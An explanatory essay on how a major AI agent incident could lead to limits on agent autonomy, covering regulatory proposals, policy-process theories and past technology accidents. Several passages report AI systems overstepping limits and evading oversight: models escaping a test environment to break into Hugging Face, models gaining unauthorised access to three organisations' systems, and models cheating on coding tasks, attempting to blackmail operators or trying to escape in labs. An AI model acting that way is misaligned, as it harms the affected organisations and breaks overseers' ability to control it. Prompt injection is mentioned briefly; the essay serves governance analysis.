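# How a major AI incident could lead to limits on autonomous agents and slower adoption

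## AI agents, incidents and the forms a restriction can take

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools, accounts or machines. People use agents to write software, answer customers, sort email and shop, often with nobody watching each step. Of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 24 were released or gained major new abilities in 2024 or 2025. Governments are still deciding how much an agent may do before a person has to check it. A serious and widely reported failure might push them towards strict limits, which might delay the use of agents in shops, banks and offices, though both steps are uncertain.

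### From answering to acting

There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that even the leading companies differ, with OpenAI stressing independent work on the user's behalf and Anthropic stressing a model's control over its own process and tools. The common element is action. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), the law professor Ellen Goodman writes that agents "do, not just propose".

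Suppose someone's printer has died and they want a new one for under €200, delivered by Friday. A chatbot can suggest a few printers, but the person has to buy one. An agent with a web browser, a shop account and a stored bank card can make the purchase itself. It searches several shops, opens the product pages, and rules out printers that cost too much or would arrive too late. Then it logs in, puts one in the basket, fills in the address and pays. If the printer never arrives, the agent requests a refund. Each step relies on the results of earlier ones, so an agent that misreads a product page may buy the wrong printer and then order ink for it.

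Meta claims much the same abilities for Muse, the personal agent it launched in Britain on 24 November 2026. The company lists online purchases, refunds and car-insurance renewals among Muse's tasks, according to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*.

The difference matters for regulation because a chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its output, as Staufer and colleagues note, whereas an agent can do harm directly. Their criteria for including a system in the index offer a practical definition of an agent. The system had to be able to make at least three tool calls (uses of an outside program or service) without step-by-step instructions, and it needed "write access", the ability to change things as well as read them.

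The index also shows two products that can shop but differ in autonomy. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops at the checkout for the user's approval, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, completes the purchase without stopping once the user has started the task.

### Two ways to measure autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent may do, and for how long, before a person has to approve or check its work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a developer's choice, separate from the system's capability. Their five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the printer example, the operator makes every choice and the agent carries it out. The approver sees one screen before the payment, while the observer only gets a receipt.

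Legal wording is vaguer. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), uses the phrase "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". An inspector cannot check for "some degree" of independence, so a rule on autonomy needs to specify something that can be counted.

One option is to restrict an agent's permissions: which accounts it may open, whether it may send messages or only draft them, how much it may spend, and which of these actions need a person's confirmation. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades organisations' choices on a five-step scale. At the bottom, an agent runs a bounded task only when a person calls on it; at the top, people set policies and leave the decisions to the agent. An auditor can read permissions before the agent has done anything, which is a big practical advantage.

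Users also tend to relax approval requirements as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default needs the user's approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. That is plausible for software, where a user can run the code to see whether it works, but less obviously so for a tax return, which can't be tested in the same way.

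A list of permissions can also fail to show what an agent can do by combining them. Reading someone's mailbox and sending email are both ordinary permissions, but an agent with both can forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The other way to measure autonomy is therefore to count how many actions the agent completes between human checks.

Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research built a regulatory proposal on this idea in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025). The proposal addresses human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, but its mechanism would work for smaller harms too. Osogami starts from the measure regulators already use, the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. However, much of an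 agent's skill comes from computation at the time of use, which that threshold doesn't count.

Developers can forbid obviously dangerous actions, but harmless actions can combine into a harmful sequence, and whether they do depends on the state of the world. In the standard mathematics, the state after T steps, *s*_T, depends on the previous state and the previous action through a probability *p*(*s*_T | *s*_{T−1}, *a*_{T−1}). Each earlier state depends on the one before it in the same way, so a regulator would need to know the starting state *s*₀, and nobody can observe the whole state of the world. Osogami therefore proposes dropping the states and judging only the actions, *a*₀, …, *a*_{T−1}, whatever the starting state.

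The simplest version of the rule raises the cap one action at a time. If experience shows that all sequences of up to T−1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take T actions in a row. After that, it must stop or continue under close human supervision. A developer or deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use) would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, the cap and the method of counting, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. An authority would review the submission and decide. The agent would count its actions and shut down at the cap, and companies that cheat would face legal penalties.

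The proposal's effect depends almost entirely on how actions are counted. Osogami suggests counting actions with an outside effect and leaving out internal steps, such as the generation of single words. But the proposal lets developers define an action, and one who counts "buy a printer" as a single action can let an agent do far more within the same limit than one who counts every click. Osogami sees the developers' incentive as healthy because it makes them spell out what an agent may do. A sceptical regulator would worry that they will lump many steps into one action. Testing is also a problem, because even ten possible actions allow ten billion different sequences of length ten. Nobody can test "all" of them, so in practice the evidence would be a record of past runs that went well. For agents that work together, Osogami would count their joint actions, but concedes that there is no solution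 yet for agents that combine by accident.

Companies mostly measure how long agents work unsupervised, rather than how many actions they take. In Anthropic's data, the median unsupervised stretch in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Time is a poor proxy for actions because a faster model does more per minute. These figures also cover only one product and predate the stronger models of later 2026.

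### What makes an incident major

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment (reproduced in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard.

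That classification suits engineers, but in politics visibility matters at least as much. A major incident here therefore means a failure serious and visible enough to draw national attention, whether or not it hurts anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a sealed test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attention the break-in drew is enough to make it a major incident. By contrast, if a faulty agent overcharged a hundred thousand shoppers by two euros each, the OECD would count it as an incident, but it might never be reported on the evening news.

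### Six forms of restriction

The mildest restriction is incident reporting, which leaves the agent free to act but requires the company to tell an authority what happened. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement for Muse between Meta and Britain's data-protection regulator. The usefulness of incident reporting depends on what the reports contain. Ezell and colleagues want them to include activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used, because public incident databases rely on voluntary submissions and usually lack the agent's written reasoning. Without the log, nobody can tell whether the printer agent misread a page or followed an instruction that a fraudster had hidden in it, an attack called prompt injection.

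Testing and audit go further, because someone examines the agent before release or at intervals afterwards, and a bad result can keep it off the market. In *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues advise companies to test powerful agents under realistic and hostile conditions to see whether they respect restrictions, wait for approval and resist manipulation. A rule requiring outside testing would change practice in much of the industry. Staufer and colleagues found public documentation of third-party testing for only 3 of the 30 agents they studied.

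Limits on access, running time or spending apply even when the agent has passed every test. Osogami's cap on consecutive actions is one example, and a ceiling on what a shopping agent may spend is another. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that respondents to a consultation by Britain's digital regulators called spending ceilings and clear "off" switches essential.

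An approval rule requires a person to authorise certain actions before the agent takes them. The most detailed example for everyday use is Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 and which Parliament and Council have yet to agree. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains how it would work. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a set price), or none. Whatever the consumer chose, if the agent's provider earns a payment for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose it and get the consumer's consent. If the consumer had chosen to confirm none, an agent funded only by subscriptions could buy a printer without asking, but one that earns a commission from the shop would still need consent. The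 article excludes financial services, so the rule would not apply if the same agent renewed the consumer's car insurance.

A shutdown order comes from an authority or a court and slows, suspends or stops a system. The closest example for a shopping agent came from a commercial dispute. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Comet, but a US appeals court vacated it about three months before the Commission's proposal. The judges held, on the record before them, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under the federal computer-fraud law, as William Fry reports. A shutdown order also requires a working way to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for 4 that run on their own. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once.

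The strictest form is a ban on a class of use. Osogami cites the agreement between the United States and China that AI systems should not control nuclear weapons, and a call by Cohen and other researchers to forbid developing agents that plan over long periods far better than people do.

This ranking goes by how much each form takes away from the agent, but a form that takes away more can burden businesses less. The nuclear ban places no burden on a retailer, for example, while a rule that a person must approve every action could make most agents pointless.

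### Blanket and targeted restrictions

Any of the six can be blanket or targeted. A blanket restriction applies to agents in general, whatever their use or record, while a targeted one applies to a single company, model, sector or kind of action. The October 2026 guidance from the Financial Stability Board, the global standard-setter for finance, is targeted. The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector* reports that banks should set risk-based triggers for human approval. Osogami's cap would also be targeted, with different action lists and limits for different types of agent.

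The case against blanket rules is that AI agents have little in common. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that identical standards produce either "unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". Blanket rules are also hard to write because they must define what they cover, and the definition of an agent is disputed. The proposed Digital Fairness Act uses the term "automated system", which William Fry reads as broad enough to include software that reorders household supplies.

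An approval rule limited to irreversible actions would apply to far fewer tool calls than a blanket rule. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% looked irreversible. That figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls from partial information, but even if the true share were several times higher, the narrower rule would still apply to only a small fraction of calls. The counter-argument is that a targeted rule requires someone to know in advance which actions are dangerous, and a surprising incident would show that they did not.

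### From an incident to slower adoption

A major incident could slow the spread of AI agents in five steps: the incident happens, the public pays attention, officials act, their action limits agents' autonomy, and adoption slows. The process could stop at any step.

Some incidents go undetected for a long time. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and one of those intrusions had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Attention can also fade before a legislature has drafted anything, and official action may not be aimed at limiting autonomy. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act of June 2026 is mainly a competition and consumer-protection measure. Goodman explains that it would give agents duties of loyalty to their users and require the largest online platforms to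 admit independent agents, which would give agents more to do.

The last link, from limits on agents to slower adoption, is the least certain. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* observes that agents save less time and effort if users must confirm every action, and Anthropic argues that such a requirement would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion. A narrower limit could even help adoption, if people who would never let an agent use their bank card freely would use one that has to ask before paying.

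Adoption can also slow without government action. A developer can require user approval by default, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. A deployer can cut an agent's permissions, suspend it or retire it. A retailer's contract can allow outside agents to check an order but not request a refund, and Solicitors Journal reports that some online platforms have already restricted agents. Companies can impose these limits within hours of an incident and lift them just as fast. Private limits also make it hard to test whether government restrictions slow adoption after an incident, because the slowdown may have nothing to do with governments, even where a new law follows.

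## Theories of how an accident leads to a rule

For more than fifty years, political scientists have studied how shocks lead to new rules. The classic work is mostly about American politics and predates AI agents, so applying it to them takes some inference. It still offers fairly definite ideas about how quickly a restriction would come, how much it would cover and how long it would last.

### Shocks and policy windows

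In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compares the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He treats them as focusing events, sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem. A later review, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, adds that focusing events are rare and that they reveal possible future harms as well as present ones. Their effects also vary over time and between fields, so even a big disaster doesn't guarantee major reform.

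The response to an accident depends a lot on which groups are organised. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) describes how groups try to expand or contain an issue after an event. Suppose a popular shopping agent drains thousands of bank accounts over a weekend. Consumer groups would say that agents can't be trusted with money. The developer would say that one release had a bug, which it has now fixed. Researchers on political communication call the consumer groups' framing "thematic" and the developer's "episodic". If the thematic framing wins, a blanket restriction becomes much more likely. On Birkland's account, attention arrives quickly and the breadth of any restriction depends on this contest, but a rule won't necessarily last.

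Attention also achieves little if nobody has a rule to propose. This is a central idea of John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that Kingdon divides policymaking into three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as needing action. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have already worked out. The politics stream consists of the public mood, changes of government and pressure from interest groups. Occasionally a policy window opens, which is a chance, often brief, to join the three streams.

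Someone has to connect a proposal to a problem, and Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. The study guide SuperSummary describes them as investing their time, reputation and money in a policy they favour. They keep their proposals ready and wait for a suitable problem, then must act quickly, because the policy window closes as soon as people feel they have dealt with the issue or give up on getting action. The Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, adds that a window can also close because no single alternative emerges. That is a real risk for rules on agents, since reformers could push for anything from incident reports to a ban.

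If Kingdon is right, the rule that follows an accident is often one that somebody wrote before it, perhaps for another purpose. In Washington, Senator Warner's draft, mainly a competition measure, was about a month old at the time of the Hugging Face break-in. In Brussels, the Commission's approval rule has been pending since November. The same accident could therefore lead to different restrictions in the two places because different drafts already exist there. A legislature with a finished text probably has a better chance of acting within the window than one that starts drafting after the accident. Kingdon's framework is much less informative about how long rules last, because it deals with how proposals get adopted and not with what happens to them afterward.

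### What remains when attention fades

The older theory is more useful for explaining durability. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem is serious and unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle.

At first, only experts or interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the government can fix the problem fairly soon. People gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Some get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. Another issue then replaces it, and the old one gets only brief, occasional attention.

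Downs didn't think every problem goes through this cycle. He thought it typically applies to problems that harm a minority, result from something that benefits a majority or a powerful minority, and aren't exciting enough to hold people's attention. The problems caused by AI agents seem to fit this description. Most people who use a shopping agent will never lose money to it, and nearly all of them will save some time. An AI system escaping from a test environment is exciting, but repeated escapes will become less so.

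The timing of the third stage matters, but Downs left it vague. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that the public might discover the costs either before or after the government acts. Suppose a parliament is considering a rule that a person must approve every purchase an agent makes. If voters realise during the debate how tedious this would be, the bill will probably be weakened or dropped. If they realise it a year after the vote, there will already be a law, an office that enforces it and staff whose jobs depend on it. The costs of limits on agents may become obvious unusually early, because users notice an extra confirmation screen on the first day.

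Downs wrote that the institutions governments create at the peak of public attention "almost always persist" and often have some effect even after the public has moved on. His cycle suggests that a restriction would come during the alarm or not at all, start out ambitious, narrow as people recognized its costs, and then remain in force for a long time.

Peters and Hogwood tested part of this by coding 2,071 cases between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade for these changes, which fell during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. In the areas where they could make the comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

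That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The "1930s" in the data start in 1933, while the "1970s" run to mid-1982, which inflates activity after the peak. Adjusting for the number of years changes the result for transport, where activity peaked in the 1960s. The government made about 2.2 changes a year before that decade and about 1.8 a year after it. In welfare, which also peaked in the 1960s, the yearly rate still roughly doubled. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that reorganising an agency isn't the same as changing what it does.

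They also found that after a wave of new organisations, much of the later activity was replacing them with others that had similar tasks. In commerce, replacements made up 38% of all changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. By analogy, an office set up to license AI agents might well survive in some form, but ten years later it could have a different name, a different parent ministry and a narrower remit.

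### Alarm that feeds on itself

Downs took public alarm more or less as given. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to explain how it grows. They started from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, the more people talk about a risk, the larger it seems, and so they talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein applied this idea to how governments regulate hazards.

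Two processes drive the cascade. In the informational one, people who know little about a risk learn from what others appear to believe. In the reputational one, as Kuran and Sunstein describe it, people distort their public responses to stay socially acceptable. After the weekend of drained bank accounts, someone who has never used an agent might conclude that agents are dangerous because all her colleagues seem to think so. A member of parliament might privately consider the risk small but keep quiet, because nobody wants to defend the software that took a pensioner's savings. His silence then makes the alarm look more unanimous than it is. Activists can also set off a cascade deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein call those who do "availability entrepreneurs". Their campaigns sometimes do good by drawing attention to a serious risk that had been neglected.

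*Controlling Availability Cascades* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2012) describes how the mechanism reaches the law through legislators, agencies and courts. It can cause harms ranging from inconsistent health regulations to mass anxiety about foods with no scientifically confirmed hazard. This theory gives the strongest reason to expect a fast and broad restriction on agents, because a frightened public has little patience for distinguishing a shopping agent from one that sorts email. The restriction may also have little to do with the size of the danger. It is less clear how long the restriction would last. The alarm could collapse as fast as it grew, but if Downs is right, the restriction would remain afterward.

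Cascades may also help to explain why countries would react differently to the same technology. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that national differences in risk perception are partly due to availability and social processes such as cascades. An accident at a German bank, for example, would probably be easier to recall in Frankfurt than in Sydney. Concern for reputation can also keep people quiet. Where worrying about AI looks foolish, worried people will say less about it, and an accident may cause hardly any alarm.

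### The debate over AI warning shots

People who work on AI governance discuss much the same question under the name "warning shots". A warning shot is an AI failure that causes limited harm but shows that greater harm is possible. Some campaigners openly hope for one, which others find repugnant. People in the field also disagree about whether a warning shot would lead to new rules.

One approach is to compare past shocks that led to international agreements with shocks that didn't. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 produced two binding conventions within five months, while the pandemic treaty that followed COVID-19 took over three years to negotiate and has no direct enforcement authority. From such cases, analysts have drawn up a list of conditions that seem to help:

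- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The political interests of the main countries point the same way.
- A workable solution is ready.
- A trusted institution can bring governments together and draft a text, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did after Chernobyl.

AI does poorly on several of these. Attribution can be simple, as it was for the Hugging Face break-in once OpenAI had recognised its own models, but it can also be slow and confused. One thought experiment imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care machines in many hospitals and lets patients die to save costs. The first hospital blames a power cut, the second blames a faulty update, and one patient's relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

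However, the list comes from a handful of famous cases, and it's easy to find conditions that fit so few. The list is also meant for treaties, and limiting agents at home is much easier. A government needs a cause that people accept, a proposal and enough votes, but the harm doesn't have to cross a border and rival countries don't have to agree.

Other analysts add that, to lead to a rule, the event should be sudden and surprising, and should turn people against AI instead of making them want more of it for protection. Technical sophistication seems to matter less than disruption to daily life. The 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's control systems, but it caused queues at American petrol stations and got the White House involved. More sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid made little lasting impression outside the security community. If that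 pattern holds, a payments agent that makes a simple mistake and leaves people unable to buy groceries could do more to bring about regulation than a sophisticated break-in at a platform most voters have never heard of.

Some people are more hopeful and think politics can change without a catastrophe. They argue that concern about AI has grown for years, and very fast since the start of 2026. Public statements by experts, fear of job losses and smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in all draw attention. Politicians also have a personal stake that they lack in most accidents, because a large enough AI disaster would kill them too. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 offers some support for this view, because several governments later set up AI safety institutes even though the release was not a disaster. However, the international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced only non-binding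 declarations.

One objection is that people get used to incidents. If each is slightly worse than the last, none may feel like a break with the past. Small incidents can still leave behind reporting channels, draft laws and officials who know whom to call, all of which remain useful even if the public has stopped paying attention.

The gloomiest view comes from *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 for If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for halting frontier AI development. It lists models that cheated on programming tasks, tried to blackmail their operators or attempted to escape in laboratory settings, and describes the world's reaction as "a collective shrug". It suggests that a real disaster might not help much either, because developers could use it to argue for going faster. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say that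 the world urgently needs better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

COVID-19 is the website's main example of a warning that people failed to act on. The possibility that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic didn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. The example is mostly fair, but according to a note on the same page, by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding such research. That looks like a late and narrow response.

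There are two reasons to give this pessimism less weight for agents. *If Anyone Builds It* urges governments to act now, and its case is stronger if waiting is hopeless. It is also mainly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A disaster caused by a clumsy agent would be weak evidence about superintelligence, and people might reasonably refuse to draw the connection, but it would be strong evidence about clumsy agents. It would therefore support limits on what agents may do unsupervised much more directly than a halt to frontier development.

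The website also compares AI failures with air crashes, after which investigators can usually find out what failed and the regulator can order a repair to that part. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer typically retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong. The regulator then has no part to name in a narrow rule. It could accept the developer's assurance or restrict the whole class of systems, but neither is very satisfactory.

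### Overreaction and underreaction

Kuran and Sunstein warn that governments may do too much after a scare, while If Anyone Builds It warns that they may do too little. Both could happen after the same accident. After the drained bank accounts, a legislature might require human approval for every online purchase, even an €8 ink cartridge, but leave alone the agents that write and run code inside companies, where a failure could do far more damage. If Anyone Builds It gives another example of a forceful response to the wrong target. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, planned by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some officials had already wanted to do so, and the attacks gave them an excuse, which fits Kingdon's theory.

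The proposed remedies conflict. Kuran and Sunstein propose government structures that shield civil servants from mass demands for new regulation, and an accessible scientific database so that people depend less on popular misperceptions. Those who fear underreaction want finished proposals and trained advocates ready to use public pressure while it lasts. A well-shielded agency might study the accident carefully and reach the right answer only after that pressure has faded. The database is easier to defend, but one for agents would have few entries at first as long as submissions are voluntary.

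A mistake is worse if it can't be undone. A legislature can repeal a burdensome approval rule, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe, which favours acting early, at least against the most severe risks. Sunstein would reply that precautions create hazards of their own, so it's impossible to be cautious about everything at once. For example, a blanket limit on agents would also hold back the ones that find and repair security flaws. A temporary rule with a fixed review date might partly address both worries, although Downs's point about persistence is a reason to doubt that it would stay temporary.

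### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers help to show how the links combine. Suppose that after a serious incident, the probability of attention lasting long enough to force officials to respond is 0.8. Given that attention, the probability of a binding rule is 0.5. Given such a rule, the probability that it is a blanket limit on agents is 0.25. The chance of a blanket limit is then

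0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10.

The whole sequence, ending in a blanket rule, has a probability of only 0.10, although each step looks fairly plausible by itself. The probability of any binding rule is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, made up of 0.30 for a targeted rule and 0.10 for a blanket one, so a targeted rule is three times as likely. The most likely outcome, at 0.60, is no binding rule.

| Link | Illustrative value | Chance of a blanket limit if this link rises by 0.1 | Chance of a blanket limit if this link is certain |
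|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting attention after the incident | 0.80 | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| Binding rule, given attention | 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.200 |
| Blanket limit, given a rule | 0.25 | 0.140 | 0.400 |

The last link matters most here because it has the lowest probability, and adding a fixed amount to the lowest of the three probabilities raises their product the most. A proportional change, such as halving, has the same effect on the result whichever link it applies to. Even guaranteed attention would raise the chance of a blanket limit only from 10% to 12.5%. With these numbers, a campaigner for or against such a limit should focus less on press attention than on how people interpret the accident and whose draft is ready.

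These values are not estimates, because the theories describe mechanisms without supplying probabilities, and nobody has a large set of comparable AI accidents to count. The result also depends heavily on the values chosen. Using 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives about 2%, while 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5 gives about 33%. The three values tend to move together, because a horrifying accident would probably raise all of them. The calculation also leaves out other routes to a rule, such as a regulator using its existing powers while the public is paying attention to something else. Each country would need its own values.

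If five incidents each had an independent 10% chance of leading to a blanket limit, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But the outcomes wouldn't be independent. The fifth incident would be more likely than the first to lead to a limit if small incidents build political will, and less likely if people get used to them.

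## What happened after accidents with earlier technologies

The theories don't provide probabilities, but past accidents give some idea of how quickly governments act, how much they restrict and how long the limits last. Five cases are useful: the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the 2010 "flash crash" in automated share trading, the accidents involving Uber's and Cruise's self-driving cars, the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX, and Italy's block on ChatGPT. Most began with a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but Italy's block began with a data leak that much of the public never heard about.

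In the table, the days run from the accident to the first limit that an authority placed on use.

| Case | Harm | Days to first restriction | Breadth | Length | What lifted it | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No immediate deaths; about 140,000 people left home | About 40 | Reactors of the same make; also all new operating licences | Weeks to months; licences about 11 months | Repairs, retraining, new safety rules | No new orders for decades, but output doubled in the 1980s |
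| Flash crash, 2010 | US share index briefly down 9% | 35 | All trading in large US shares, but only during sudden price moves | Still in force, in revised form | Nothing | Automated trading carried on |
| Uber, 2018 | One death | 8 | One company in one state | Nine months until tests resumed in another state | New safety procedures | Uber shrank its programme; rivals carried on |
| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | 22 | One company in one state | Permanent for driverless service | Nothing | Cruise closed; Waymo grew fast |
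| 737 MAX, 2019 | 346 deaths in two crashes | 1 after the second crash, 133 after the first | One aircraft model, almost worldwide | 20 months in the US, nearly 33 in China | New software and pilot training | Airlines flew other models |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Leak of chats and payment details | 10 | One service in one country | Four weeks | Privacy notices, user rights, an age gate | Small and disputed change in programmers' output |

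The last column lists what happened afterwards, and some of it would have happened anyway.

### Reactors that nobody was ordering

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, but officials contradicted one another for days, and a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up had opened less than two weeks before the accident.

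In early May, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered other reactors by the same manufacturer to stay shut until their owners had made changes and retrained staff. It also stopped issuing operating licences for new reactors of any make until February 1980. That pause came closest to a blanket restriction among the five cases, but most existing reactors kept running. The new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency planning applied to the whole industry and remained after the alarm had faded, much as Downs would have predicted. In December 1979, the industry also set up its own inspection body, which compared plants to put pressure on the worst performers.

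US reactor orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Demand for electricity had slowed after the oil crisis, interest rates had gone up, and projects were running far over budget. The accident probably made the decline worse, because the new rules raised the cost of unfinished plants and utilities cancelled many of them in the early 1980s. No utility ordered another reactor for decades.

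Other measures of use went up. The regulator licensed more than 40 reactors to run at full power in the nine years after the pause, nearly all of them ordered long before the accident, and American nuclear output more than doubled between 1980 and 1990. France, whose government had committed to nuclear power in 1974, connected around 40 reactors during the 1980s. Whether an accident slowed adoption therefore depends on whether adoption means new orders, completed plants or electricity produced. The same problem will come up with agents, because a company can cancel a new project while its existing agents do more work every month.

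### A rule that came before the explanation

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the investigation by the two US market regulators, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This pushed up the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, then regained much of the loss within half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, some as low as a cent a share.

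The first safeguard to work was an existing one in the futures exchange's computers, which paused trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon afterwards.

In June, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, approved a new circuit breaker that would stop trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. The investigators published their explanation of the crash more than three months later, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with having contributed to it by placing fake orders. The SEC didn't need to know the cause of the crash, because the rule depended only on how far and how fast the price moved. A similar rule for agents might freeze an account whenever money leaves it unusually fast, whether the agent has a bug, has been tricked by a fraudster or is doing exactly what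 its owner asked.

Another rule from that year fits Kingdon's account. In November the SEC required brokers to check customers' orders automatically before they reached an exchange. It had proposed the rule in January, almost four months before the crash.

Industry estimates put high-speed firms' share of American stock trading at around 60% in 2009 and around half in 2012. The decline more likely came from calmer markets after the financial crisis, which left less profit for firms that rely on rapid price changes, and from competition, which cut margins further. The crash is an unlikely cause, because a rule that stops trading for five minutes on rare occasions could hardly have reduced their share that much.

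### One company stops, another expands

Uber and Cruise both ran into trouble with cars that drove themselves, and in both cases the restrictions stayed with the company.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and the supervising employee was looking at a phone. Uber immediately stopped its tests everywhere, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test eight days after the crash. Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pennsylvania that December and sold its self-driving unit two years later. Also in December 2018, Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, launched a paid ride service near Phoenix, not far from the crash site.

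On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because of the accident and partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented what had happened. Cruise later admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

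The accident clearly slowed down Cruise, but Waymo kept growing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Cruise's collision reports to the state fell from between six and eight a month to almost none because its driverless cars were no longer operating. Waymo went from about 10,000 rides a week in the spring of 2023 to more than 150,000 in the autumn of 2024. California let Waymo expand into Los Angeles a little over four months after suspending Cruise.

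The state's records of autonomous test miles seem to contradict this, but they leave out miles driven in commercial service, where Waymo's growth took place. Test miles peaked at 1.05 million in August 2023 and hadn't passed that level by November 2024. A company that moves from testing to carrying passengers appears in these records to be cutting back.

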